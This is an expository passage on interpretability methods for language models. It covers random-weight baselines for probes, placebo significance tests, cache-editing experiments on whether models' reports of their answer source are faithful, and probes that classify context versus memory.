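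In one experiment, researchers used simple classifiers to predict from BERT's internal activations whether a film review was positive. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than classifiers applied to 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words in a review carry information about its sentiment, and some of that information survives random processing. In a similar test on parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model gave better results than the random copies.

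The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. Each has a counterpart in a study of inserted context:

| Failure | Example with inserted context | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A few queries happen to show a large shift | Add queries and report a confidence interval |
| A poor type of explanation | Additive scores can't describe two redundant sentences | Compare the predictions with new removals |
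| Several explanations fit equally well | Either of two sentences is enough to produce the answer | Run the prompt with each sentence alone, both and neither |
| The measurement doesn't match the claim | A rise in the probability of "mouse" is taken as a change in what "letter" means | Use a query whose answer contains neither word |

The paper focuses mainly on the third failure because better estimates don't fix it. If either sentence is enough to cause the change, a test that keeps one and deletes the rest will confirm whichever sentence it keeps as the source. The researcher can rule out the explanation that only the first sentence matters by running the prompt with the second alone. Until then, the data fit both that explanation and the one in which either sentence is enough.

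The paper's significance test can be adapted to use placebo insertions. The researcher measures the shift from the real insertion and from B placebos, then calculates

p = (1 + number of placebos with a shift at least as large) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 99 placebos produce a shift at least as large as the real insertion does, p is 4/100, or 0.04. With 20 placebos, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The calculation is valid only if the real insertion would behave like another placebo when the property under study has no effect, so the placebos should match it in length, form and position. A study that tests many insertions also needs to correct for the number of tests, which the salmon analysis did not do.

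Running an attribution method on a language model with random weights tests whether its results depend on what the model learned in training. Inserting text can still change the random model's probabilities, and that change is a real effect of the insertion on that model, but it can't depend on anything learned in training. If the method highlights the same tokens in the trained and random models, the pattern probably comes from the tokens' position or from how often they occur. In the priming study described earlier, Kodner and Gupta used a similar idea when they replaced the network with a model that had access to only three words.

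### Asking the model

It would be simpler to ask the model where its answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) investigated what determines how a model answers this question. They gave four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?", then asked whether the model's answer came from the document or from its own knowledge.

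A language model stores keys and values for each token in a cache and uses them to process later tokens. Afendulev and colleagues edited this cache after the model had answered a question but before they asked it where the answer came from. In one test, the document said that the capital of France is Tokyo, and the model answered "Tokyo". They then deleted the document's part of the cache or replaced it with the cache of an irrelevant document. In every case, the model still reported that the answer came from the document. When the model had answered from memory, adding a document that supported the answer never changed its report either. The models could quote the replacement document, so the edit had worked.

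The model's report depended on the stored state of the question and answer. The researchers took pairs of runs in which a model had given the same answer after different documents, and copied the cache for the question and answer from one run to the other. In every case, the report then matched the run the cache came from. Copying the cache from a run with the same kind of document never changed the report.

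These results show that the model doesn't produce the report by checking its answer against the document again. The report relies on information stored while the model was answering. The document may still have influenced the report, because it had already affected the cache for the question and answer before the edits.

That information may reflect which evidence was available as well as which the model used. When the document said "The capital of France is Paris", the expected report was that the answer came from the document. But the same models answered "Paris" after a sentence about snow, so removing the document would probably not have changed the answer. Further experiments suggest that the information has some connection with use. The researchers found a direction in the stored values that distinguished supporting documents from irrelevant ones. When they shifted the values along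 this direction while two of the models were answering, 51 to 85 per cent of answers switched source, even though the instructions favoured the original source.

The 100 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the reports are accurate. Afendulev and colleagues excluded runs in which the answer or the original report differed from what they expected, which removed up to 8 per cent of runs in most conditions and nearly a fifth in one. They also used simple facts and one wording of the question about the source. To test whether a model's reports are reliable, a researcher would have to remove the document, rerun the whole conversation and compare the effect with the reports.

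### Reading the source from the model's activations

Brink and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to tell whether an answer came from the context or from memory. Each training example allowed only one source. They removed a name from a Wikipedia passage if the model knew it, so that the model had to recall it, and left the name in if the model didn't know it. This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

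The best probes scored 0.95 to 0.96 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1. Classifiers that used only the text of the passage scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording reveals some of the answer but far from all of it. A simpler probe correctly classified 92 to over 99 per cent of examples from two other question-answering datasets.

The prompt contains the answer in only one of the two groups of training examples, so a probe could succeed by detecting a repeated word. To test this, Brink and colleagues placed the correct answer in an unrelated passage. The simpler probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's fell to 0.541, close to guessing. Repetition therefore seems to explain part of the simpler probe's success and most of the more complex one's. Another test paired facts that the model knew with irrelevant passages. The probe correctly attributed 92 per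 cent of the answers to memory, so it was not just detecting whether the prompt contained a passage.

When the model could answer from memory and the passage also stated the fact, the probe attributed 87.1 per cent of the answers to the context. Brink and colleagues take this as evidence that models usually rely on the context when both sources are available. But the probe's training data contain no such cases, and there are no correct labels to check the result against. Removing the passage wouldn't show which source the model had used, because it could then give the same answer from memory. A better test would be to change the name in the passage and see whether the answer changes with it, although the conflict between the two sources might itself affect which one the model uses.
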